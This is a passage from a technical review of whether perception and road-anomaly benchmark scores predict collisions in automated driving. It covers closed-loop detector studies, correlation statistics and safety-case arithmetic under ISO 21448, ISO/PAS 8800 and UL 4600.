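| Distance-weighted IoU (higher is better) | 92% | 2% | Verge |
| Simplified PKL (lower is better) | 2.65 | 0.001 | Lane |

Only the planner-based score distinguishes the dangerous miss. In plain IoU, errors on the verge outweigh those in the lane by 16 to 1. Distance weighting raises that ratio to 40 to 1, because it gives extra weight to near objects, which already cover more pixels.

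Counting each object once would remove the effect of size but not the false assumption that nearer objects are more dangerous. Li and Yang criticise an existing metric that weights errors by the inverse cube of the sum of the distance ahead and the distance to the side. That metric would weight missing the object on the verge (40 / 13)³ ≈ 29 times as heavily as missing the one in the lane.

The planner-based result depends on the assumed probabilities, though. If the planner had never learned to avoid small boxes, it might slow down with a probability of only 10% when it receives both boxes. The simplified PKL for missing the box in the lane would then fall from 2.65 to about 0.02, although the box is just as solid.

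### Choosing the weights and the planner

Under the collision formula, a miss should be weighted by λ · (a − c), where λ is how often such encounters occur and a − c is how much detection lowers the chance of a collision. Distance, TTC and required braking are rough substitutes for a. None of the metrics includes λ, which is unknown for road debris.

A planner-based score can also reflect c. If a planner ignores small boxes even when it receives them, c is as high as a, and a PKL near 0 is correct for that vehicle. But that score would mislead someone choosing a detector for a vehicle with a better planner. Li and Yang therefore warn against comparing scores from different planners and recommend testing the planner first.

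Such testing would be especially necessary for road anomalies. Philion and colleagues trained their planner on ordinary traffic in Boston and Singapore, where cars probably had to avoid few crates or mattresses. The seven planners in the ExceptionDrive test steered into the hazard region in more than three quarters of scenes. If a planner often fails to avoid hazards, a serious detection miss may hardly change its plan.

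Risk-weighted metrics don't depend on a planner, but someone has to choose the numbers they use. Suppose that under EPSM a car's system misses one object with a criticality of 0.99 and a severity of 0.9, and detects ten others with a criticality of 0.5 each. With the weights of 16 and 4 for the worst errors, S_obj is 0.36, which is "very bad" on EPSM's scale. If every object counted equally, it would be 0.85, or "very good". The researchers chose their settings after what they describe as large empirical studies, but they did not estimate the 16 and the 4 from crash rates. The injury models behind the severity values are based on crash data, but they describe what happens after an impact, not how likely a missed object is to cause one.

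### Use in road anomaly benchmarks

As of October 2026, none of the main road anomaly benchmarks appears to have adopted a risk-weighted or planner-based metric. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (July 2026) still lists average precision and FPR95 as the primary metrics of LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. In September, Delić and colleagues also reported the share of anomaly pixels found when 5% of normal pixels are wrongly flagged, as well as scores for separate objects and for known classes. None of these measures accounts for risk, and neither does the consistency score of Rai and colleagues, though it does take time into account.

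Some tests already use a crude relevance weight by ignoring everything outside the road area. In the example with the two boxes, this would remove the box on the verge, so the dangerous miss would show in the score. But it wouldn't distinguish between two boxes in the lane at different distances.

A better weight would be easiest to add to LostAndFound, because its pairs of images let researchers estimate distances. They could calculate the braking that each missed obstacle would require at several speeds and report the results separately instead of combining them into one score. PKL would be much harder to add because it needs a map, the positions of surrounding road users and a planner that reacts sensibly to obstacles such as crates.

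## Whether perception scores predict driving outcomes

In the tests of PKL and TIP, people judged which perception errors looked more dangerous. A more direct test is to drive the same vehicle with each of several detectors in turn and count the collisions. This is closed-loop evaluation, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. Road anomaly benchmarks are open-loop, because they score a model's output on recorded images, and that output doesn't affect which images come next. The two kinds of test can give conflicting results, partly because a vehicle that keeps re-planning can make up for some perception errors, as Kaul and colleagues point out.

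### Sixteen lidar detectors in one simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector for 72 hours each on data from the CARLA simulator and kept a copy of each from the halfway point, giving 16 detectors. Each detector supplied a simulated car with boxes around other road users. A tracker linked the boxes over time, and a neural network called PlanT planned the path. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so nearly all perception errors came from the detector.

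Schreier and colleagues tested each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in six simulated towns. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions across the 16 detectors. They report the correlations without their signs, so 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

| Score | Correlation with collisions | 95% interval, 16 detectors | 95% interval, 8 detectors |
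|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted by nearness | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.98 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.55 to 0.98 |
| Average precision, adjusted for heading | 0.894 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Planner-based, average displacement | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 | 0.14 to 0.96 |
| Planner-based, final displacement | 0.653 | 0.23 to 0.87 | −0.10 to 0.93 |

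Average precision, like AuPRC, is the area under a precision-recall curve, but it counts whole objects. A detected box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 70%. The two displacement scores measure how far PlanT's path moves when PlanT receives the detected objects instead of the true ones. One averages the distance along the path, and the other measures it at the end.

The results suggest that plain scores carry some information about crashes, even though they weight all errors equally. If the scores and collision counts follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.907 means the better-scoring of two randomly chosen detectors has fewer collisions about 86% of the time. For a correlation of 0.770, it has fewer collisions 78% of the time.

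Schreier and colleagues' results are also evidence against the view that planner-based scores are better predictors. The displacement scores did worse than average precision, even though they had the advantage of using the planner that drove the car. However, Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or TIP. Li and Yang had already objected that a large change in the plan can be harmless and a small one dangerous, which may be why displacement did worse. Displacement is also an average over all frames, so a dangerous error that lasts half a second hardly affects it.

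Weighting by nearness favoured the wrong detector in the example of the two boxes, but it may have succeeded here because the routes were urban, and a slow car can still stop for an obstacle a short distance ahead. Schreier and colleagues add that many collisions probably happen when the detector misses a road user directly in front of the car. Weighting also lowered the correlation with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weight favours defensive cars, which complete less of their routes. A car that gets stuck early also has fewer chances to collide, so part of the 0.955 may reflect distance driven.

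### How firm the correlations are

The intervals in the table come from Fisher's transformation, the usual method for correlations. It converts the correlation r into

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of detectors, and converts the two results back. For 0.907 and 16 detectors, z is 1.51 and the margin is 0.54, which gives 0.75 to 0.97.

This method assumes 16 independent detectors, but two copies of the same detector probably make similar errors. The last column shows the other extreme, in which each pair adds no more information than a single detector. The truth is probably in between. Even in the last column, the correlation for average precision is clearly above zero, but the correlation for average displacement could be close to zero.

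The order of the scores is less certain, and overlapping intervals can't settle it because all the scores come from the same drives. By a standard test for correlations that share an outcome, the gap between NDS (0.907) and average displacement (0.770) is significant at the 5% level only if the two scores have a correlation of at least about 0.86 with each other. The gap between NDS and average precision (0.903) is too small to matter.

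The detectors also differed a great deal in quality, partly because Schreier and colleagues included half-trained copies on purpose. A wide spread makes a high correlation easier to obtain. If the relation and its scatter stay the same but the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u, the correlation becomes

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

If the detectors' scores were spread a quarter as widely, the correlation would fall from 0.907 to 0.47, and the better-scoring detector would have fewer collisions only about 66% of the time. Schreier and colleagues recommend the scores for rough comparisons. The best methods on RoadObstacle21 have very similar scores, so 0.47 is probably the better guide for choosing among them.

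Finally, Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores from recordings of the same drives in which they counted the collisions. If the car failed to detect a vehicle and drove into it, that error both lowered the score and added a collision. Public benchmark scores come from other recordings, so they have no such link to the drives whose outcomes they are supposed to predict.

### Known vehicles and unknown obstacles

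Inferring crash risk from a score rests on four premises. This study mainly tests the first, that the score weights errors by how much they matter. Its design largely guarantees the other three.

The second premise holds because the scores and the collisions come from the same streets. The detectors had also trained on CARLA data, so the cars and pedestrians in the test resembled those in their training data. An anomaly detector, by contrast, has to find objects unlike those it was trained on, often on unfamiliar roads and with a different camera.

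The third premise holds because PlanT performs very well in CARLA and receives the kind of boxes it expects. The car must not hit any real vehicle or pedestrian, but it doesn't have to avoid every unknown object. The software would also first have to turn an anomaly map into boxes.

The fourth premise holds because the traffic is dense. The 36 routes total only about 54 km, yet they produced enough collisions to compare detectors. A car that meets one road obstacle every 100,000 km would probably meet none in that distance. False alarms also matter less in dense traffic because cars often have to slow down anyway.

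The study also doesn't show whether AuPRC, which counts pixels instead of objects, would predict collisions as well as average precision does. Component F1 is more like the scores that predicted collisions well.

### Weak links in steering and planning

Earlier studies mostly tested networks that steer the car, and found weaker links between errors on recorded data and driving performance. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues (2018) trained a range of such networks and let them drive in a simulated city. Schreier and colleagues summarise the result as little or no correlation between prediction accuracy and driving performance. But Codevilla and colleagues also found offline metrics whose correlation with driving performance was more than 60% stronger than that of mean squared error, so the strength of the link depends heavily on the metric.

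Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and online tests of three steering networks in more than 700 scenarios. The offline tests measured the average difference between the correct and the predicted steering angle. Large offline errors always led to severe safety violations when the networks drove, but the offline tests missed many of the violations that occurred. For these networks, a low offline error was therefore weak evidence of safe driving.

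Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed violations to errors that accumulate over time. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase always point half a degree too far left, the car is 1 m out of position after 25 m, which takes less than two seconds at 50 km/h. If the error instead alternates between left and right every frame, the car stays close to its path, even though the average size of the error is the same. Similarly, scattered and consecutive missed detections can produce the same average error but affect driving differently.

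Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the offline test could replace the driving test, but found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. According to Schreier and colleagues, a later replication with better methods found a closer relation, so the gap is probably smaller than it appeared in the original study.

How well a planner's test score predicts its driving depends greatly on which score is used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners that other researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The open-loop scores in the last three rows come from NAVSIM, which checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the vehicle. The outcome is the driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with reactive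 traffic.

| Open-loop score | Planners | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| No collision at fault | 8 | 0.45 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Overall NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |

The first figure appears to be wrong, because the seven pairs of values that Wang and colleagues list give −0.14. With seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

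The 0.45 correlation doesn't directly show how well a safety score predicts crashes, because the outcome is a driving score that also depends on how much of the route the car completes. The planner SafeDrive has the best collision score, 99.5, but ranks fifth in driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, although they describe the version of Bench2Drive used for these results as counting slow driving separately. Timeouts could still explain part of the drop. The collision scores also range only from 97.8 to 99.5, a narrow spread that lowers the correlation.

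Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of models as data and computing power increased. The relation did not hold between families. A score may therefore be more reliable for a developer comparing versions of one detector than for someone comparing unrelated methods on a public leaderboard.

### Collisions with detected vehicles

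A perception score can't predict collisions well if most of them happen for reasons other than perception errors. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined this for DiffusionDrive, a network that plans from camera images. The study used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that reconstructs real scenes and adds a vehicle on a collision course. It counted that vehicle as detected if the network's recall for it was at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 m. The table gives the share of test runs for each type of scenario.

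| Scenario | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal approach | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side approach | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

The network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions (27.8 / 29.0), so c contributes far more than m in the collision formula. Over all runs, collisions were less common after a miss (17%) than after a detection (30%). Most misses involved stationary vehicles, which DiffusionDrive usually avoided anyway, so the lower rate doesn't show that misses are harmless. In frontal approaches, 79% of misses ended in a collision, compared with 56% of detections.

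The true share of pure planning failures is probably somewhat below 95.9%, because a vehicle that the network detects too late can still count as detected. With a stricter recall limit of 70%, the estimate falls to 89%. The scenarios are also difficult by design, and the other vehicles belong to a known class.

Seyam and colleagues found stronger evidence when they then retrained only the planning part of DiffusionDrive and of a similar network, SparseDrive, on 50 dangerous scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. The perception part didn't change, so any perception score on a fixed set of images would have stayed the same.

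They also tested three other kinds of training data and compared closed-loop collisions with those on Challenger, an open-loop test in which another vehicle passes close to the recorded path. The table shows the collision rates.

| Added training data | SparseDrive, open-loop | SparseDrive, closed-loop | DiffusionDrive, open-loop | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 28.0% | 1.67% | 37.5% |
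| Recovery from a wrong position | 0.94% | 23.8% | 0.86% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hazards | 0.91% | 17.9% | 0.78% | 34.3% |
| Vehicles that pass closely | 0.87% | 19.1% | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Scenes aimed at the planner | 0.86% | 12.2% | 1.02% | 19.2% |

Seyam and colleagues conclude that open-loop results do not track closed-loop safety on these planners. This holds for DiffusionDrive, where the version with the fewest open-loop collisions has the most closed-loop ones, and the rank correlation across the five versions is −0.30. For SparseDrive, however, the correlation is 0.90, so the two collision rates rank the versions in nearly the same order. Each correlation is based on only five versions, and some of the open-loop differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

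Schreier and colleagues varied the detector and kept the planner fixed, while Seyam and colleagues varied the planner and kept perception fixed, so their findings are compatible. A perception score can therefore rank detectors for one vehicle but be useless for comparing vehicles with different planners.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted only the collisions that braking could have prevented. Their method first searches the whole image at low resolution. It then adds hypothetical objects to the planner's input to find where an undetected object would change the planned action, and examines those places in more detail. They compared it with the same detector at four fixed resolutions, on 155 CARLA routes with three runs each. Perception affected only the simulated car's braking, and its steering followed the route without reacting to other road users.

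A collision counted as preventable if it wasn't a side or rear impact and the need to brake arose early enough, which at 50 km/h means at least 2.7 seconds before impact. Most collisions on these routes were not preventable by this definition, so the total number of collisions would have been a poor measure of the detectors. The second column below gives the F1 score for deciding correctly when to brake, averaged over three data sets of real recordings.

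| Image given to the detector | Braking F1 on recordings | Necessary brakings missed per run | Unnecessary hard brakings per run | Runs with a preventable collision (of 465) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels wide | 34.8% | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| 512 pixels wide | 57.8% | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| 960 pixels wide | 60.6% | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Full resolution | 61.6% | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| Chosen by the planner | 64.4% | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

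The five systems rank in the same order by F1 on real images as by missed brakings in the simulator. F1 is a poorer predictor of unnecessary braking, which is most common at full resolution. Recall alone would have been misleading, because the 320-pixel system had the highest recall on the real images, 72.6%, but missed more necessary brakings in the simulator than any other system. The systems differed slightly between the two tests, however, because the simulated versions lacked some trained parts that estimate distance and approach speed.

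The collision counts are too small to rank most of the systems. At the observed rates, distinguishing the 512-pixel version from the 960-pixel one would take about 2,600 runs per system. Pham Cong and colleagues therefore say their experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

Most perception errors don't lead to a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) covers 1,200 simulated runs from a search for perception errors in the driving software Apollo. Only 11 runs ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination.

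### A study that would test anomaly scores

As of October 2026, no published study appears to correlate anomaly segmentation scores with collisions. Some papers argue about the link without testing it. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) calls one of its own FPR95 results "abysmal" but maintains that the vehicle would still be safe. The method searched for obstacles only where another network recognised road, and the paper assumes that the vehicle would drive only there. That assumption is plausible, but whether it holds depends entirely on the planner, and a vehicle that fails to recognise much of the road may also stop unnecessarily.

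A proper test would resemble the one by Schreier and colleagues but use anomaly detectors instead of lidar detectors. Researchers would test several planners, keeping each one fixed while they changed the detector. They would also run each planner once with perfect information about obstacles and once with none. If the two runs led to almost the same number of collisions, the planner would be making little use of obstacle detection, and no detector score could predict its crashes.

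Realistic encounters are harder to arrange. Simulating ordinary driving until obstacles appear would take far too long, so the researchers would have to simulate the encounters directly. They could test each kind of obstacle, speed and type of road separately, then weight the results by how common each is. Crash reports provide rough weights. Reporting the results separately would let others recalculate the total when better weights become available.

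Some of the necessary objects already exist in *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), which models highway work zones in CARLA with 30 variations of debris, including boxes, rubbish bags and scattered papers. This mixture is useful because a vehicle should avoid some of these objects and can ignore others. In half of the scenarios, a vehicle ahead blocks the view. However, the paper's collision rate is open-loop, since it only checks whether planned paths cross obstacles.

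The researchers would set the thresholds before the test so that every detector produces the same number of false alarms per 100 km of ordinary road. They would also delay each detector's output by its computing time.

Driving outcomes include unnecessary braking and any rear-end collisions that follow, as well as collisions with obstacles. In the example of detectors A and B, one additional hard braking every 500 km was enough to cancel B's advantage. To show with 95% confidence that a detector stays below that rate, the researchers would need about 1,500 km without any such braking. At the speed of Schreier and colleagues' simulation, which took three days for all 36 routes, this would take 83 days per detector on one graphics card, or about six weeks for 50 detectors on 100 cards. They could save much of this time by running the detectors on recordings first and simulating only the places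 with false alarms.

Chance affects every collision count, so the measured correlation between scores and collision rates is weaker when each detector is tested in fewer encounters. Suppose that detectors lead to a collision in 20% of encounters on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between detectors. If the true correlation with a score is 0.9, the expected measured correlation is about 0.64 with 25 encounters per detector, 0.80 with 100 and 0.87 with 400.

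The number of detectors determines how precise the correlation is. The table gives 95% intervals for three possible results.

| Independent detectors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 | 0.31 to 0.89 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

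About 50 detectors would be a sensible minimum, since a correlation of 0.7 would then rule out both a very weak and a very strong relation. Chan and colleagues had only 11 methods in their first obstacle results. Researchers could reach 50 by combining scoring rules with different networks and training sets, but related detectors would add less information than independent ones. They should also report the correlation among the best detectors separately, because a few very bad ones could make the overall correlation high.

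Researchers would need to calculate each score twice, once on the public benchmark and once on images from the simulator. If only the simulator score predicted collisions, the benchmark's obstacles and roads would be the likely problem. If neither did, the problem would more probably be the metric or the planner. Simulated images can confuse detectors trained on photographs, so a smaller test with soft obstacles on a real track would have to confirm the result.

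## What a score can support in a safety case

Until such a study exists, a company that wants to rely on an anomaly score has to argue for its relevance step by step. It would do this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because a car that is safe enough in traffic jams at 60 km/h may not be safe enough at 130 km/h.

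A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into smaller claims until a test or analysis can support each one. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier work left a gap between claims about the vehicle and claims about its components. One template they discuss contains two sample claims: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate, and replacing the detection rate with an anomaly benchmark score, such as an AuPRC of 95%, would leave the same gap.

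### What the standards require

According to *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), the hazards that ISO 21448 covers in automated vehicles often come from the inherent limits of sensors. A camera model that labels a crate as road is a typical case, because nothing in the car has broken.

For vehicles that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests dividing the vehicle's acceptable risk into performance requirements that engineers can verify for each component. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object that the standard is vague about how to do this. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system.

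ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it start with a safety argument and a set of requirements for the AI system, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains. They derive the requirements from the system's safety tasks, the inputs it has to handle and weaknesses that appear in operation, among other things. But Werling and colleagues note that the standard assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the component.

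UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but sets no minimum perception score. A company could cite an AuPRC under any of the three standards, but it would have to show how the score relates to crashes.

### A lost load on a motorway

Salay and colleagues offer a template for this link, called ISCaP. For each hazard, it multiplies three probabilities:

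P(crash) = P(scenario) · P(misperception | scenario) · P(crash | scenario and misperception)

The factors correspond to λ, m and a in the collision formula. Werling and colleagues use a similar product but add the chance of an injury:

injury rate = λₛ · p_b · p_c · p_i

Here λₛ is the rate of the scenario, p_b the chance that the vehicle behaves dangerously in it, p_c the chance that this leads to a collision, and p_i the chance that the collision injures someone.

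Suppose a car is driving at 100 km/h on a motorway, and a wooden crate has fallen from a truck into its lane. The dangerous behaviour is failing to detect the crate in time to brake. In an illustrative example, Werling and colleagues assume that human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. A company that wants to halve this rate could allow 75 and assign 2% of those to lost loads. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

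| Quantity | Assumed value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal injuries allowed from lost loads | 1.5 per billion hours | Crash statistics and the company's own allocation |
| Encounters with a load in the lane (λₛ) | 1 per 1,000 hours | Recordings from ordinary driving |
| Chance of a collision after a miss (p_c) | 60% | Simulation |
| Chance of a severe or fatal injury in a collision (p_i) | 1% | Crash statistics and crash simulations |

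The highest acceptable chance of a miss is then

p_b = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻³ × 0.6 × 0.01) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

or one in 4,000 encounters. If loads are ten times as common as assumed, the limit falls to one in 40,000, so the unknown encounter rate directly affects how good the detector has to be. The company could also change the product instead of the detector. At 60 km/h the car needs only about 32 m to stop, and a collision is less likely to injure anyone. Werling and colleagues say that such changes to the product usually reduce risk the most.

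*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that, for highway driving in general, severe misses must be rarer than 10⁻⁴, presumably per hour, for the vehicle to match the severe accident rate of human drivers. The calculation assumes that the miss rate doesn't depend on speed, which may not hold entirely, according to the paper. Camera geometry makes the assumption doubtful, because a faster car has to detect an obstacle from farther away, where it covers fewer pixels.

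The limit of one in 4,000 applies to whole encounters, so the company still has to convert it into a limit for single images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies ISCaP to a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. Suppose that the car likewise hits the crate only if the detector misses it in 14 particular frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the per-frame miss rate q has to satisfy

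q¹⁴ ≤ 1/4,000

which allows the detector to miss the crate in 55% of frames. If the detector always misses the same crates, the limit is 0.025%. The same vehicle-level requirement can therefore lead to image-level requirements that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

For Salay and colleagues, this conversion depends on what causes the errors. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by a reflective car, since its surface stays the same. Errors caused by a crate the colour of asphalt would not be independent either, since its colour also stays the same.

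They also divide each scenario by conditions that affect perception, such as lighting. Suppose that 90% of encounters with crates happen in good visibility, where the vehicle misses one crate in 10,000, and 10% happen in glare on a wet road, where it misses one in 500. The overall rate is

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/500 = 0.00029

or about one in 3,400, which breaks the limit. Glare accounts for over two thirds of the misses. In RoadObstacle21, 22% of the images show the sun reflecting off a wet road, so even a pooled miss rate from that test would give glare more than twice its weight on this imaginary motorway.

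### Where a benchmark score would fit

A benchmark result could support the lowest level of this argument by giving the share of images with a dangerous miss in one scenario and one condition. Salay and colleagues call such a figure a risk-aware metric and contrast it with generic metrics such as AuPRC, which count every deviation from the correct answer as an error. For the crate, researchers would count only misses of objects in the lane, at distances where braking still helps, using the vehicle's camera and threshold. RoadObstacle21 has 30 motorway images, but it lacks the measured distances needed to select the relevant ones.

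The company would also need limits on false alarms and misses at the same threshold. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for lidar detectors, because changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. It calls for both a target for wrong detections and a minimum share of real cars that the detector passes on to the planner. The paper presents its results as findings about the detector, not about which driving scenarios are safe, because tracking, sensor fusion and planning come between the detector's output and the vehicle's behavior.

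The amount of data is also a problem. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle misses at most one crate in 4,000, the company would need about 12,000 independent encounters without a miss. A perfect result on all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 would show only that the miss rate is below 0.8%, even if every obstacle were an independent test. That is implausible because the obstacles come from only eight scenes.

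Salay and colleagues suggest an upper limit for the error rate that fails in exactly this situation. They add a margin to the measured rate m from N images:

m + z · √(m(1 − m) / N)

where z depends on the desired confidence. If a detector finds all of 40 crates, m is 0 and so is the margin, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero. An exact calculation gives 7.2% at 95% confidence.

Using several sensors can greatly reduce the amount of data a safety case needs. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car doesn't react is about 1 in 90,000. Demonstrating this rate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

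With the same rule, each sensor could miss about 0.9% of the crates and the car would still meet the limit of one in 4,000. About 330 encounters without a miss would demonstrate this for one sensor, so a test about as large as RoadObstacle21 could be useful if its encounters were independent and realistic. But the company would also have to show that the sensors fail independently. If two of them share a weakness that makes both miss one crate in 4,000, that weakness alone brings the car to its limit.

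### What the benchmark makers claim

The people who build these benchmarks are mostly careful about what they claim for them. Chan and colleagues write that SegmentMeIfYouCan "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and that its images are far too few to represent every possible anomaly. Yan and colleagues write that "benchmark performance does not establish deployment readiness", because DriveOSS covers a limited range of places, sensors and objects. They want it to complement broader safety validation, not replace it.

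Both warnings appear after the papers' conclusions, and the wording elsewhere is sometimes less cautious. Chan and colleagues include FPR95 "to consider the safety point of view" and call the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 "realistic and hazardous", although their first example is stuffed toys. Shoeb and colleagues describe FPR95 as "more safety-relevant" than AuPRC. Tian and colleagues' claim about preventing crashes is stronger still, but none of these groups measured crashes.

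A lower FPR95 has some relevance to safety because it means fewer false alarms, but it doesn't mean fewer missed obstacles.

Training that raises a network's anomaly score can also make it worse at segmenting ordinary objects. When Shoeb and colleagues trained a network with outlier exposure, its AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 rose from 43% to 82%, but its mean IoU on the ordinary Cityscapes classes fell by about 2 points. In their tests, training for RbA lowered mean IoU by 2.5 points. They consider such losses highly undesirable because vehicles meet known objects far more often than unknown ones. If the loss includes missed pedestrians, the better anomaly detector could cause more crashes than it prevents, but mean IoU doesn't distinguish missed pedestrians from slightly less exact outlines, which may do no harm.

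### Using a score as a screen

A bad benchmark score might show that a detector is unsafe, even if a good score can't show that it is safe. The benchmark would then work like an eyesight test for drivers, which excludes some people without showing that the others drive well. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) apply this reasoning to segmentation. They label each road image with visual hazards, such as glare, blur or fog, and argue that a system isn't robust against a hazard if it fails a significant number of the tests with that hazard. They also include 15 images outside the system's intended use, such as one of an aquarium, to check whether the system lowers its confidence.

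The screening argument is statistically sound because rejecting a bad detector takes far fewer tests than approving a good one. Suppose a detector may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000, and researchers test it in 30 independent encounters. If it misses three, the result is almost conclusive, because a detector that met the requirement would have only about a 4 in a million chance of missing exactly three. If it misses none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, well above the 0.1% allowed.

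However, this only shows that the detector fails its own requirement. The vehicle may not need the detector to be that good, for instance because another sensor may detect the objects it misses. Suppose lidar and radar each miss one crate in 1,000 and all sensors fail independently. The table shows how often the vehicle would miss a crate under two rules for combining the sensors.

| Crates that the camera misses | Vehicle's misses if two sensors have to agree | Vehicle's misses if one sensor is enough |
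|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| 20% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If the vehicle reacts whenever any one sensor detects a crate, it meets the limit of one in 4,000 even with a broken camera, but it also reacts to every sensor's false alarms. If two sensors have to agree, the vehicle meets the limit with a camera that misses 10% of the crates but not with one that misses 20%. Whether a poor camera result counts against the vehicle therefore depends on the other sensors and the rule for combining them.

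Lidar and radar compensate for the camera only if they detect what it misses. A flat board may return little signal to either. If lidar and radar always miss the same crates, a vehicle with the single-sensor rule and a broken camera misses one crate in 1,000, which is four times the limit.

A poor score can also reflect conditions that the vehicle never meets. A detector that fails in snowstorms may be acceptable in a system that switches off in snow. One that can't find a small box at 127 m may be acceptable in a system limited to 60 km/h. A screen should therefore report results separately by hazard, as WildDash does, and by distance.

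The choice of metric can also decide which methods pass. In DriveOSS, a version of the network Mask4Former3D with RbA scoring has the highest average precision, 12.6%, but it has to flag every ordinary point to catch 95% of the obstacle points. LIDO has an average precision of only 4.4%, but it flags 33% of ordinary points at the same detection rate, the lowest share of any method (a measure called FPR95). A screen based on average precision could pass Mask4Former3D and reject LIDO, while one based on FPR95 could do the opposite.

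The argument for screening detectors by benchmark score is strongest when no other part of the vehicle can make up for a detector's failure. If a camera is the only sensor that can find a flat board and its detector misses most boards in clear daylight, engineers have good reason to reject the detector without any driving tests. A drop from 95% to 93% AuPRC is not a good reason to reject a detector without those tests.

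### What fleet crash statistics show

Crash statistics from vehicles in service avoid the chain of assumptions because they measure the outcome directly. But they reflect the whole vehicle, including its speed, routes, brakes and planner, so they don't show which component made it safe. A fleet with a weak anomaly detector can have few crashes because its lidar finds the same obstacles or because it avoids motorways. Recall reports sometimes identify the step that failed, but there are no such reports to explain why other crashes didn't happen.

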